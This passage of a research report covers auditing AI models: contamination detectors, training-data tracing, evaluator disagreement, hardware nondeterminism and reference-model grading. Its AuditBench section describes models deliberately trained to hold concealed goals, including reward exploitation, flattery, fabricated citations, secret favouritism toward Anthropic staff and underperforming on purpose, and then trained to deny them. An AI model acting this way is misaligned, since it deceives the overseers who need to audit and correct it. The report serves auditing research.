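Dataset inference did well on Pythia. Given 2,000 documents from each portion of the Pile under test, it got 28 of 32 verdicts right, and all four errors were misses on the same source. It did worse on OLMo 2. Ai2 had trained OLMo 2 on the training questions that come with the GSM8K benchmark, but not on those for MMLU or DROP. Dataset inference flagged all three benchmarks at all three model sizes, so it was right about GSM8K and wrong about the other two. It had used each benchmark's test questions as the comparison set, and Zarzecki and colleagues suspect that these differ from the training questions in difficulty or style. If so, the method detected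 that difference rather than whether the model had trained on the questions, which is the same problem as with WikiMIA.

The other detectors had different weaknesses. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference trains a small language model to imitate the benchmark and uses the imitations as a comparison set. A benchmark contains too little text to train that model properly, so the imitations were poor and the detector missed most of the real cases. CoDeC measures whether the target model becomes less confident about a question after reading another from the same set, because examples should help less with familiar material. On Pythia, it flagged everything, whether or not the model had seen it.

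Overall accuracy is a poor way to compare such detectors, and an evaluator needs the miss rate and the false-alarm rate separately. Only three of the 18 OLMo 2 cases involved questions that were in the training data, so a program that always answered "clean" would have been right 15 times. Dataset inference was right 12 times, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference 13 times (it could not run on three cases) and CoDeC nine times.

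Zarzecki and colleagues also ran detectors on commercial open-weight models. Google's Gemma 3 was the only family that dataset inference did not flag for GSM8K, and they infer that Google probably did not train it on those questions. They may be right, but Google has not disclosed enough for anyone to check. A negative result from this detector is also weak evidence, because it missed the training questions of one medical benchmark in every medical model they tested. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends reporting "no contamination detected" as a result that depends on the method and access used, not as proof of clean data.

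In another popular test, the auditor gives the model the first 60% of the words of a maths problem and checks whether it produces the rest. One research team reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, completed 54.6% of the 500 problems in the MATH-500 benchmark word for word. A model can complete a problem it hasn't memorised if the ending is easy to guess, so this result is weaker evidence of memorisation than it looks.

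*How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) measured how often this happens. The study ran the test on seven open-weight models, using problems they should not have seen from the 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME, an American mathematics contest. With 40% or 60% of the problem supplied, no model completed any of them exactly. With 80% supplied, the models completed 8.6%. The figure was 6.2% for the 2026 problems alone, although that contest took place after all seven models were released. AIME problems often end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which may be all that is left to guess at 80%. Short remainders also raised the flag rate on MATH-500, where a looser version of the test flagged Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31.5% of problems with at most eight words left, against 5.5% of those with at least 25.

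The test probably also misses real contamination. DeepSeek made one of the seven models by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had completed more than half of MATH-500. After discounting completions that models from other families could also produce, Anand found almost no sign of memorised problems in the fine-tuned version. The fine-tuning may have removed the word-for-word recall while leaving the benefit of having seen the questions. Anand considers this result consistent with a miss but not proof of one, because earlier studies of how further training changes the signs of contamination did not cover fine-tuning on another model's outputs.

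Olmo 3 was also among the seven, and its published training data should have shown which problems it had been trained on, but nobody had built a searchable index of that data. Anand searched OLMo 2's data instead. The test flagged Olmo 3 on one of the 28 problems found in a large web dataset, and on 16 of the 163 found in none of the data searched. On this rough evidence, the flags have little to do with exposure. But Ai2 had removed known benchmark questions from the later stages of Olmo 3's training, so OLMo 2's data is an unreliable guide to Olmo 3's, and the study could not calculate a miss rate. Published data is of limited use to an auditor until somebody makes it searchable. Anand suggests repeating the experiment on OLMo 2 itself.

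### Which training text produced this output?

Ai2's OLMoTrace is a tool for tracing a model's words back to its training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe how it works on a response from OLMo 2:

1. It finds every stretch of the response that appears word for word in the training data and is not part of a longer matching stretch.
2. It keeps the stretches that are least likely to match by accident. To do this it multiplies together the frequencies of a stretch's tokens, which favours long stretches with rare words. The number it keeps is 5% of the number of tokens in the response, or 23 stretches for a typical response of 458 tokens.
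3. It retrieves up to ten documents that contain each stretch.
4. It merges overlapping stretches, and excerpts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the prompt and response as a whole.

The search covers 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, and takes about four and a half seconds. It is this fast because Ai2 sorted the data in advance, so the program can look up a phrase much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary.

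Anyone with the data can confirm a match by opening the document, but whether the document is relevant is a matter of judgement. A human expert rated the relevance of matched documents for 98 conversations on a scale from 0 to 3, and the average was 1.90 for the top document and 1.43 for the top five. Ai2 adjusted the settings afterwards. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat a match as the cause of the output. The model may have learned the phrase from a different document, or from many.

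OLMoTrace can also miss a source that does not match exactly. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. It did well on seven-token snippets. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points below another method on a measure of how highly each ranked the true source, because every renamed variable broke the match.

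To show that a text caused an output, one would have to train the model again without it and see what changed. Influence functions estimate the result of that experiment without running it. In the standard formula, the influence of a training text *z* on an output *q* is

*I*(*z*, *q*) = *g*(*q*)<sup>T</sup> *H*<sup>−1</sup> *g*(*z*)

The vector *g*(*z*) describes how the loss on the training text changes as the model's weights change, and *g*(*q*) does the same for the output. If the two point in similar directions, training on the text should have made the output more likely. The matrix *H* describes the curvature of the loss, and its inverse adjusts for some weight changes affecting the loss much more than others. *H* is far too big to compute for a language model, so every practical method approximates it.

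In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested three approximations by retraining. They trained small GPT-2-type models in pairs, one on a full dataset and the other on the same data without any sentence containing a chosen feature, such as reflexive pronouns ("the boy hurt himself"). Where the full model got an example right and the other did not, the missing sentences were presumably responsible, so a good tracing method should rank them near the top.

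The results depended heavily on the feature. For sentences such as "there are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked training sentences contained the right construction. For reflexive pronouns, the figure was at most 30% in the largest model, while an ordinary keyword search scored 100%. For facts, such as which city is the capital of Poland, at most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both the city and the country. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that benchmarks disagree about whether keyword search or influence-type methods trace facts better.

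Some of the apparent errors may be reasonable answers, since many of the highly ranked sentences without a reflexive pronoun were related, such as "the boy hurt his knee", and a model could well learn grammar from those. Facts were hard to isolate even by retraining. Sindlinger and colleagues identified 3,221 facts for which their Wikipedia data contained enough support. The full model got 20.5% of them right, and a model retrained without the supporting sentences scored only 3.2 percentage points lower. The full model got only 261 facts right that the retrained model missed. The models seem to have guessed many of the other correct answers or pieced them together from indirect evidence. An auditor can use a training record to find which texts could have caused an output, but showing which ones did requires retraining, and so far researchers have done that properly only on small models.

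### Facts planted in the model

Researchers can know which hidden goals and habits an audit should find by training them into a model on purpose. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known exercise of this kind from Anthropic, published by Marks and colleagues in 2025. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the way its training rewarded it and to conceal that objective. Four teams who did not know the objective investigated the model, and three found it.

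Success by three out of four teams is encouraging but statistically weak evidence, because the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 99%. The same people cannot repeat the exercise, since they now know the answer. In a similar exercise by another group, auditors who could only converse with the models failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

AuditBench uses 56 models instead of one and replaces the human teams with an AI investigator, which can start afresh as often as needed. All the main models derive from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and inventing citations on AI safety. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model either on conversations that demonstrated it or on 40,000 documents that described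 it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder method that showed them only good, non-revealing answers or a harsher one that also penalised confessions. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two planting methods and the two methods of training against confession gives 56 models.

Sheshadri and colleagues checked that the planting had worked by putting each model through 50 scenarios designed to bring out its planted behaviour. A second model graded the responses. All 56 models showed their planted behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did.

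The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It questioned each target, sometimes with an extra tool, and submitted ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess matched the planted behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. A tool that altered the target's internal activity to make the target more "honest" lowered the rate to 22.3%, because the target began reporting faults it did not have.

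Some of the models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely noticed this in ordinary conversation. When a tool made the target write the user's side of the conversation, the imaginary users kept saying that they worked at Anthropic. With that clue, the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

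Audit success depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the target model. Averaged over all tools, the success rate was 51.3% on models that had learned from documents and had milder training against confession, and 22.2% on models that had learned from conversations and had harsher training. The best tool overall succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the easier group, but on the harder group no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor who had tried that tool only on the easier models would have badly overestimated it. Even the hardest models may be easier to audit than a model whose behaviour arose naturally, because brief training on one narrow behaviour tends to leave readable traces inside a model.

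AuditBench also doesn't measure how often an investigator raises false alarms, which a regulator would need to know. Its success rates can't show this, because all 56 models have a planted behaviour and the investigator gets ten guesses. It would be useful to add models with nothing planted and count how often the investigator reports a planted behaviour in them. Scoring those reports would take some care, because the original Llama has quirks of its own, and an investigator that correctly reported one of them would be marked wrong.

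### How much a flag is worth

False alarms matter because most of what auditors look for is rare. Suppose a detector for leaked test questions is tested on a fully documented model and flags 80% of the leaked questions and 10% of the clean ones. A regulator then uses it to check a closed model for leaks from a benchmark of 1,000 questions, 50 of which have leaked.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
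|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Clean | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flags are correct, or about 30%. The detector is no worse than it was on the documented model, but clean questions outnumber leaked ones 19 to 1, so wrongly flagging a small fraction of the clean questions produces more flags than correctly flagging most of the leaked ones. If half the questions had leaked, 89% of the flags would be correct.

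In general, if *s* is the share of leaked questions that the detector flags, *f* the share of clean questions it flags and *p* the share of all questions that leaked, then the share of flagged questions that actually leaked is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). The regulator does not know *p*, but can estimate it from the overall share of flagged questions, *r*, because *p* = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*). Here that gives (0.135 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.05, the correct figure. A regulator that knows the detector's error rates can therefore estimate how much of a benchmark leaked, even when it cannot tell which questions did.

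The detector in this example is much better than most real ones. If its scores for leaked and clean questions follow bell curves of equal width, its AUC is about 0.93. Under the same assumption, a method with an AUC of 0.68, the best average in OLMo-Detect, would catch about 27% of leaked questions at the same false-alarm rate. About 12% of the questions it flagged would be leaked.

All of this assumes that the error rates measured on the reference carry over to the target, which is uncertain, particularly if the target is a much stronger model. If the detector flagged 13.5% of clean questions on the target instead of 10%, it would flag 135 questions out of 1,000 even if none had leaked, and the regulator would conclude that 5% had. Differences of that size occur even among small models. When Anand supplied 80% of each AIME problem to seven models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters,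 the share they completed exactly ranged from 1.7% to 13.3%.

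## Why do evaluators get different results from the same model?

In late 2024, government institutes in three countries all tested the same public model. This was close to using the model to check one another's work, but it had no assigned value and the institutes had not fully agreed on a procedure. Their scores differed, partly because of mistakes and partly because they had made different choices. Researchers have also traced differences to the hardware and software that run a model, which an evaluator may not control or even know about.

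### The 2024 pilot

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), a group of government bodies that test AI models, published the results of a joint test for its first meeting that November. The US, UK and Singapore institutes had tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on public benchmarks. They wanted to learn how to run tests jointly rather than discover anything new about Llama, and they expected some of the benchmarks to be fairly easy for it.

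On GSM8K, the collection of school maths problems, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The US and Singapore institutes used the same eight examples. The model still scored 96.4% in the US institute's test, 94.8% in the UK institute's and 89.9% in the Singapore institute's.

The institutes then shared their code and logs, read through the model's responses together, and traced the gap to two details. One was parsing, the step in which a program picks the final answer out of the model's written solution. The other was the limit on response length, because a model that runs out of tokens halfway through its working never reaches the answer. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, or about 83 more correct answers on GSM8K's standard test of 1,319 questions.

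The institutes also ran SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions cannot be answered from the text. They deliberately used different prompts to see how much the prompt affected the score. The test's F1 score measures how well the words of a response match those of an accepted answer. The UK institute gave the model basic instructions and no examples, and got 73.3. Singapore gave basic instructions and four examples, and got 77.5. The US institute spent longer on its prompt, adding detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning, and got 82.7.

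The network has since become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its *Best Practice* (2026) advises evaluators to always grade responses the same way when comparing results, but allows them to adapt the prompt to find the best a model can do. By that standard, the US score is probably the best measure of Llama's ability. But all three would have had to use the same prompt for their results to serve as a check on the evaluators.

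### Scoring the pilot as a laboratory comparison

Laboratories routinely compare themselves through proficiency testing (PT), in which an organiser gives everyone the same kind of sample and scores their results against an assigned value. Eurachem's *Understanding PT performance assessment*, a leaflet from a European network for analytical chemistry, describes several ways to do the scoring. One that calibration laboratories often use is

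*E* = (laboratory value − reference value) / √(*U*<sub>1</sub>² + *U*<sub>2</sub>²)

Here *U*<sub>1</sub> and *U*<sub>2</sub> are the uncertainties of the two values, each equal to two standard errors, which gives a confidence level of about 95%. The laboratory passes if *E* is between −1 and 1.

The pilot had no assigned value, but the US score can serve as one to illustrate the method. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* questions right, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 1,319 questions, this gives 0.5 points for the US result and 0.6 for the UK's, the same as the margins the two institutes published. Singapore published no margins, so the table uses the formula for Singapore's scores too.

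| GSM8K result | Score (%) | Standard error (points) | *E* against the US score |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | 96.4 | 0.5 | (reference) |
| Singapore, first | 89.9 | 0.8 | −3.3 |
| Singapore, corrected | 96.2 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| UK | 94.8 | 0.6 | −1.0 |

Singapore's first score fails by a wide margin, and its corrected score passes easily. The UK's score is so close to the limit that whether it passes depends on rounding. On SQuAD 2.0, the UK's *E* against the US score is about −9.4, which fails by a wide margin even though the UK institute had done nothing wrong. The formula can show that a gap is too large to be due to chance, but not whether it comes from an error or a choice.

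The formula also assumes that the two results have independent errors, but these errors are correlated because both institutes put the same questions to the same model. An unusually hard set of questions would have lowered both scores. This shared error cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other, so the formula overstates the uncertainty of the difference.

Suppose the model got 37 questions wrong in both the US and UK tests, 31 wrong only in the UK test and 10 wrong only in the US test, which would produce the published scores. Only the 41 questions with different outcomes matter for the comparison, and the uncertainty of the difference falls from 1.6 points to about 1.0. The UK's *E* becomes about −1.6, a clear failure. An organiser would need each institute's question-by-question results to do this calculation properly.

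Another weakness of *E* is that an evaluator can pass by stating a large uncertainty, which brings the score closer to zero. Eurachem's leaflet also describes a *z* score, which divides the difference by a standard deviation that the organiser sets. A regulator might prefer the *z* score, which would let it decide in advance how much disagreement to accept.

### When the grader is another model

GSM8K is easy to grade because each answer is a number. In many safety tests, evaluators have to determine whether a response is harmful, and they often use another language model as the judge. In its two later exercises, the network compared these models with human judges.

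In the multilingual exercise in early 2025, the institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* that the judge disagreed with human annotators on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. The disagreement rate was above 5% in six of the ten languages. Most often, they disagreed because the judge accepted a response that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information.

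In the Japanese results, the annotators found 81 of one model's 400 responses unacceptable, while the judge found 41. All 41 were among the annotators' 81, so the judge raised no false alarms but missed about half of the unacceptable responses. For the other model, it caught 11 of 30. An evaluator who relied on this judge would have reported that 10% of the first model's responses were unacceptable, when the annotators' figure was 20%.

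Human verdicts also vary. Some Korean annotators changed their verdicts when they saw the same response again. French and English annotators reached different verdicts on responses with similar content because they disagreed about how much detail made an answer harmful. The annotators could also see which model had produced each response and what the judge had decided, which may have made the judge look more reliable than it was.

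The network then tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. One part of the exercise covered how they handled fraudulent requests and sensitive information in nine languages. The organisers left the judges' verdicts off the annotators' main sheet. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that one judge disagreed with the annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and another on 23% to 41%. The UK AI Security Institute's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, puts the averages at about 23% and 28%.

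The judges were usually more lenient than people, but in Mandarin both judges were stricter, so no single correction would work for every language. Some disagreements arose when an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. Annotators counted this as a failure, but some judges passed it because the agent had not finished. Judges and annotators disagreed more than in the multilingual exercise, and Seah and colleagues think this is because agents are harder for judges to assess. That is plausible, but the tasks and models also differed, and hiding the judges' verdicts from the annotators may have contributed.

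Evaluators can check a judge without running the reference model. An organiser could save a few hundred of the model's responses, have several people label them independently, and send the same file to every evaluator. Since every judge would grade the same responses, any difference in the results would come from the judges.

In another part of the agent exercise, the UK, Australian and EU teams tested two open-weight models on cybersecurity puzzles and varied one setting at a time. Removing a tool or rewording the agent's prompt made no significant difference to the success rate. Doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens brought almost no extra successes. A higher temperature, the setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, reduced the success of one model and hardly affected the other. (Seah and colleagues name Model E as the sensitive one and UK AISI's summary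 names Model F, apparently by mistake.)

Chance affected the results even when the settings stayed the same. The teams gave each model ten attempts at every task. On the easier of the two benchmarks, one model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 57% of the tasks, and the other model did so for 49%. An evaluator who ran each task once would therefore get a somewhat different score each time they repeated the evaluation. According to UK AISI, the models also ran into faults in the test environment, such as missing files, on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks were still solvable, but the faults may have lowered the scores.

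The network's 2026 guidance does not cover agents in detail. Members plan to give agents particular attention next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### Rounding, batches and hardware

Two evaluators who use the same prompts, settings and grader can still get different scores, because a model's output depends partly on the machine that runs it. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and at temperature zero the software always takes the most probable one. Even then, the output can vary, because adding numbers in a different order produces rounding differences, the same ones that usually prevent exact retraining. When two tokens are almost tied, such a difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the response may change too.

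Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example in which one run of a model put "know" ahead of "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%, while another run put "have" ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. They tested four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size (the number of prompts processed together). They repeated the tests in three number formats. BF16 and FP16 both use 16 bits per number, but BF16 rounds more coarsely. FP32 uses 32 bits and is much more precise. The table gives the standard deviation, in percentage points, of each model's score across the 12 combinations on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems.

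| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

The two DeepSeek models reason at length before they answer, which gives small differences more chances to affect the answer. Yuan and colleagues also found that the models' two most probable tokens are often nearly tied. Test size also matters. Each AIME problem is worth more than three points, whereas on a benchmark of 500 maths problems the first model's standard deviation in BF16 was only 1.04 points.

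A standards body would do better to choose a longer test or specify FP32 than to allow for this variation in the uncertainty of the assigned value. For the first model on AIME, two standard deviations would be about 18 points, and a certificate that imprecise would hardly ever reveal a faulty evaluator. Yuan and colleagues recommend FP32 for anyone relying on a single run at temperature zero. Otherwise, they suggest running the model several times at a higher temperature and reporting the average with error bars.

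The number format can change individual answers even on identical hardware. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models in BF16 and FP16 at temperature zero. Repeated runs in the same format gave identical text, but 49% to 100% of responses differed between formats, depending on the model and the benchmark. With one small model, responses diverged where the two leading tokens were almost or exactly tied, while the leading token was usually well ahead in responses that agreed.

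Different text often leads to the same result. On a set of programming problems, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct wrote identical text in both formats only 26.2% of the time, but its two programs both passed or both failed on 97.6% of the problems. Results changed more often in maths, where 19% of the model's GSM8K answers went from right to wrong or the reverse. The total score can hide such changes because many of them cancel out. If 19% of 1,319 answers flipped and each flip was equally likely to go either way, the score would typically move by only about 1.2 points. An evaluator that compared answers one by one would notice a change of format that might not show in the overall score. Llama 3.1 405B would presumably show far fewer flips, since it gets nearly all GSM8K questions right.

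Du and colleagues found that running a model entirely in FP32 made it 38% slower on one type of processor. They also tried using FP32 only for the model's last calculation, and only when the two leading tokens were nearly tied. This slowed the model by less than 4% and raised the share of identical responses by as much as 36 percentage points, but the benefit disappeared when the machine handled eight or more prompts at once. Running everything in FP32 seems practical for a reference model that an evaluator runs a few times a year.

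Batch size is a particular problem for anyone who tests a model through a commercial service, because the results may depend on how busy the service is. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that these services process several customers' requests together, and that the size of the batch can affect how the software splits up its sums. The paper also cites work by Atil and colleagues, who found that accuracy could vary by ten points or more between repeated runs at temperature zero.

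### Hosts and compressed weights

Few evaluators have the hardware to run a very large model, so many pay a hosting company to do it. The company chooses the software and may quantise the weights, which means storing them with fewer bits. This makes the model cheaper to run but can change its answers. NAAIMES warns that different hosts may offer the same model "with materially different capabilities".

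In August 2025, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on several hosts, running the 30 problems of AIME 2025 32 times on each. Willison (2025) published the median scores in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* and added a second set on 20 August, after some hosts had made fixes.

| Host | First results (%) | 20 August (%) |
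|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Nebius, Fireworks, Deepinfra, Novita, Together | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| Parasail | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Groq | 86.7 | 93.3 |
| Amazon | 83.3 | 80.0 |
| Azure | 80.0 | 93.3 |
| CompactifAI | 36.7 | not listed |
| Google Vertex | not listed | 83.3 |

Microsoft found that an old version of the serving software on its Azure service had ignored the setting for how much the model should reason, so customers who asked for "high" got "medium". An evaluator using Azure could have recorded every setting correctly and still reported a score 13 points too low. CompactifAI sells compressed models and advertises that they keep their original accuracy, but the test did not support this claim. Willison had no explanation for Amazon's score.

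A reference model should be able to expose faults like these, and the comparison did expose them. Six hosts got the same score, and the others got different scores that needed explaining. OpenAI now supplies a compatibility test that hosts can use to check their set-ups. But a host could match the median of 93.3% on 30 maths problems and still handle other tasks badly, so an evaluator should test the host on questions like those in the planned evaluation.

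### Testing whether a host runs the original model

A benchmark score is a crude way to compare two copies of a model, because they can produce very different text and get the same number of answers right. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the text itself. Their method works as follows:

1. The auditor sends 20 to 25 prompts to the host, about ten times each, with the temperature high enough for the responses to vary.
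2. The auditor does the same with a copy of the published weights.
3. For each prompt, a program takes the responses in pairs and counts the positions at which both have the same character.
4. The program averages these counts over pairs from the published weights (*S*<sub>ww</sub>), pairs from the host (*S*<sub>hh</sub>) and mixed pairs (*S*<sub>wh</sub>), and calculates the distance *D* = *S*<sub>ww</sub> + *S*<sub>hh</sub> − 2*S*<sub>wh</sub>.
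5. To find out how large *D* could be by chance, the program shuffles the responses between the two groups many times and recalculates it.

If the host runs the original model, mixed pairs should match about as often as other pairs, and *D* should be close to zero. In simulations with a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for changes such as compression or a hidden text watermark. It was much worse at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones, so it is not a good way to find the number-format differences that changed individual answers in the studies by Yuan, Du and their colleagues.

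Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services from nine companies, each offering one of four Llama models, in the summer of 2024. They accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights as genuine. Eleven of the services failed, including all of Perplexity's. Perplexity's version of the smallest model was about as far from Meta's weights as an entirely different model would have been. Each audit cost less than a dollar. (Liang co-founded Together, which passed every test. The company did not see the results before publication.)

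Passing the test does not prove that a host runs the original weights. Together, one of only two companies that disclosed changes likely to affect the output, said it used compression. Failing the test also does not show how much a benchmark score would fall, since Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between the distance *D* and the difference in accuracy on programming problems.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) is more sceptical. In its experiments, the test detected compressed versions of small models less than 20% of the time. The distance was also sometimes large when a reputable host ran the correct model, apparently because of differences in serving software, and the paper concludes that nobody should fully trust the test's results. These large distances are false alarms if the aim is to catch a host that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, but they are useful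 warnings for an evaluator, because different serving software may change the score even if the host is honest.

A later test by Zhu and colleagues, described in *DiFR* (2025), makes more use of the published weights. The auditor takes one response from the host and typically 100 from a local copy of the model, then uses the local copy's probabilities to rank the host's response among the 100. If the host runs the same model, each rank should be equally likely over many prompts. The auditor must run the model, so the test suits an open-weight reference model but not a closed one. An auditor can use Model Equality Testing on a closed service only by comparing the service's responses with its earlier ones, which would show whether the service had drifted.

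### Who is right?

When two evaluators get different results from the same model, they can look for the cause by swapping parts of their set-ups. They might begin by grading the same saved responses. If their grades differ, grading accounts for at least part of the difference in results. If the grades agree, the difference must have arisen when the model produced its responses, and the evaluators can compare prompts, length limits, hosts and number formats one at a time. If each had tested a different model, they could not isolate the cause this way, because the difference might come from the models.

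Knowing why scores differ sometimes also shows which evaluator was right. A program that rejects a correct answer is faulty regardless of other evaluators' scores, and the institutes could recognise Singapore's parsing problem by reading the responses. Reading the responses would not have settled the disagreement on SQuAD 2.0, because all three scores were accurate for the prompts that produced them. When a model scores differently in BF16 and FP16, both scores are likewise accurate for the format used, so in these cases somebody has to decide which procedure to use as the standard.

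Agreement between evaluators does not prove that their scores are correct. The US and Singapore institutes used the same eight examples on GSM8K, so if those examples had confused the model, both scores would have been too low but would still have matched. If evaluators stop looking for mistakes once their scores match, they will miss any mistakes they share.

Eurachem's leaflet allows an organiser to derive the assigned value from the participants' results. This can work well with many competent participants but is risky with only three. The three institutes' average GSM8K score was 93.7% before Singapore's correction and 95.8% after it. If the network had used the first average as its assigned value, one institute's parsing and length-limit faults would have lowered that value by about two percentage points.

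NAAIMES now advises evaluators to check that their results are broadly consistent with the developer's published scores or with other published evaluations, and to investigate any large gap. This in effect treats the published score as an assigned value, though it may lack an uncertainty or a full description of the procedure. NAAIMES also suggests doing the check on a small exploratory set of perhaps two to five questions. A check that small would probably have missed Singapore's fault, because at the original accuracy of 89.9% the model would have got five GSM8K questions in a row right about 59% of the time, compared with 82% after the correction.

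## How can a score be expressed relative to a reference model?

Suppose a safety test finds that 1% of a chatbot's responses are unacceptable. Harsher prompts might have produced 3%, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary conversations go wrong. On its own, it also doesn't show whether the chatbot is safer than most. Ability scores have a similar problem, since ten points on one benchmark may represent much more progress than ten points on another.

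Comparing scores over time is also difficult. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, examined 57 documents that seven AI labs published with their flagship models. Only about a third of the agent benchmark results were comparable with those for the same lab's previous flagship. In the rest, the benchmark, its version, the choice of tasks or the supporting software differed.

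When a test score has no natural unit, a fixed reference model can serve as one. An evaluator runs the reference model on the same test as the other models and reports their results relative to its result, for example as "half as many unacceptable responses as the reference".

### AILuminate's ratio

The most developed example is AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chatbots from MLCommons, a non-profit industry association. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe how it works. The test covers 12 hazards, including violent crime, self-harm and defamation, and MLCommons keeps 12,000 hidden prompts per language for official runs. A group of AI models judges whether each response violates the benchmark's rules. The score *S* is the percentage of responses that do, and the grade depends mainly on a ratio:

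*S*\* = *S*<sub>system</sub> / *S*<sub>reference</sub>

| Grade | Condition |
|---|---|
| Excellent | *S*<sub>system</sub> of 0.1% or less, whatever the reference scores |
| Very Good | *S*\* of 0.5 or less |
| Good | *S*\* between 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Fair | *S*\* of at least 1.5 but below 3 |
| Poor | *S*\* of 3 or more |

MLCommons builds its reference from the two best-scoring models that have fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights. It uses the worse of their two results, both overall and for each hazard. If model A has an overall violation rate of 0.6% and model B has 1.0%, the overall reference rate is 1.0%. If A has a rate of 2% on defamation and B has 1%, the reference rate for defamation is 2%. The reference rates therefore may not all belong to the same model.

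Ghosh and colleagues wanted the grades to reflect what well-tuned, widely available systems can achieve today. Using the worse of two results guarantees that at least two small open models earn "Good" or better, so a developer with a lower grade can hardly argue that the standard is unattainable. It also prevents one odd model, such as one that refuses nearly every request, from setting the standard. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve as small models become safer, which would raise the standard.

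Relative grades can't show whether every system is unsafe, because some would get good grades even if all of them were dangerous. The absolute threshold for "Excellent" partly makes up for this. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* reports that none of the 15 systems in the English results reached it, and warns that a good grade does not mean a system is free of risk.

In those results, Google's Gemma 2 9b got "Very Good", so it had at most half as many violations as the reference. The reference rate must therefore have come from another small model, probably Llama 3.1 8B or Phi 3.5 Mini, which both got "Good". In the French edition of MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, Gemma got only "Good", while Mistral Large with an added output filter got "Very Good", up from "Good" in English. The grade alone isn't enough to tell whether Gemma behaved worse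 in French or the reference behaved better.

Another argument for a ratio is that it cancels some of the judge's errors. If the judge missed a fifth of both systems' violations, for example, the ratio would stay the same. But wrongly flagged responses add a similar amount to both scores, which pulls the ratio towards 1. AILuminate's judging system wrongly flags many harmless responses because it is designed to let few harmful ones through. Ghosh and colleagues argue that this has much less effect on the grades because the reference's score is inflated too, but they are only partly right, since the ratio still moves towards 1.

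For example, suppose the true rates are 0.4% for a system and 1.0% for the reference, which gives a ratio of 0.4 and a grade of "Very Good". If the judge also flags 0.5% of harmless responses, the measured rates become about 0.9% and 1.5%, so the ratio rises to 0.6 and the grade drops to "Good". The threshold for "Excellent" has no such protection, so with this judge a system that never gave a harmful response would still score 0.5% and miss the top grade.

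In mid-2026, MLCommons's safety test was still at version 1.0. MLCommons also had a draft test, version 0.5, that uses prompts written to bypass a model's safeguards. The draft measures how far a system's safety falls under attack, using that system's ordinary performance as the baseline.

### When the reference improves

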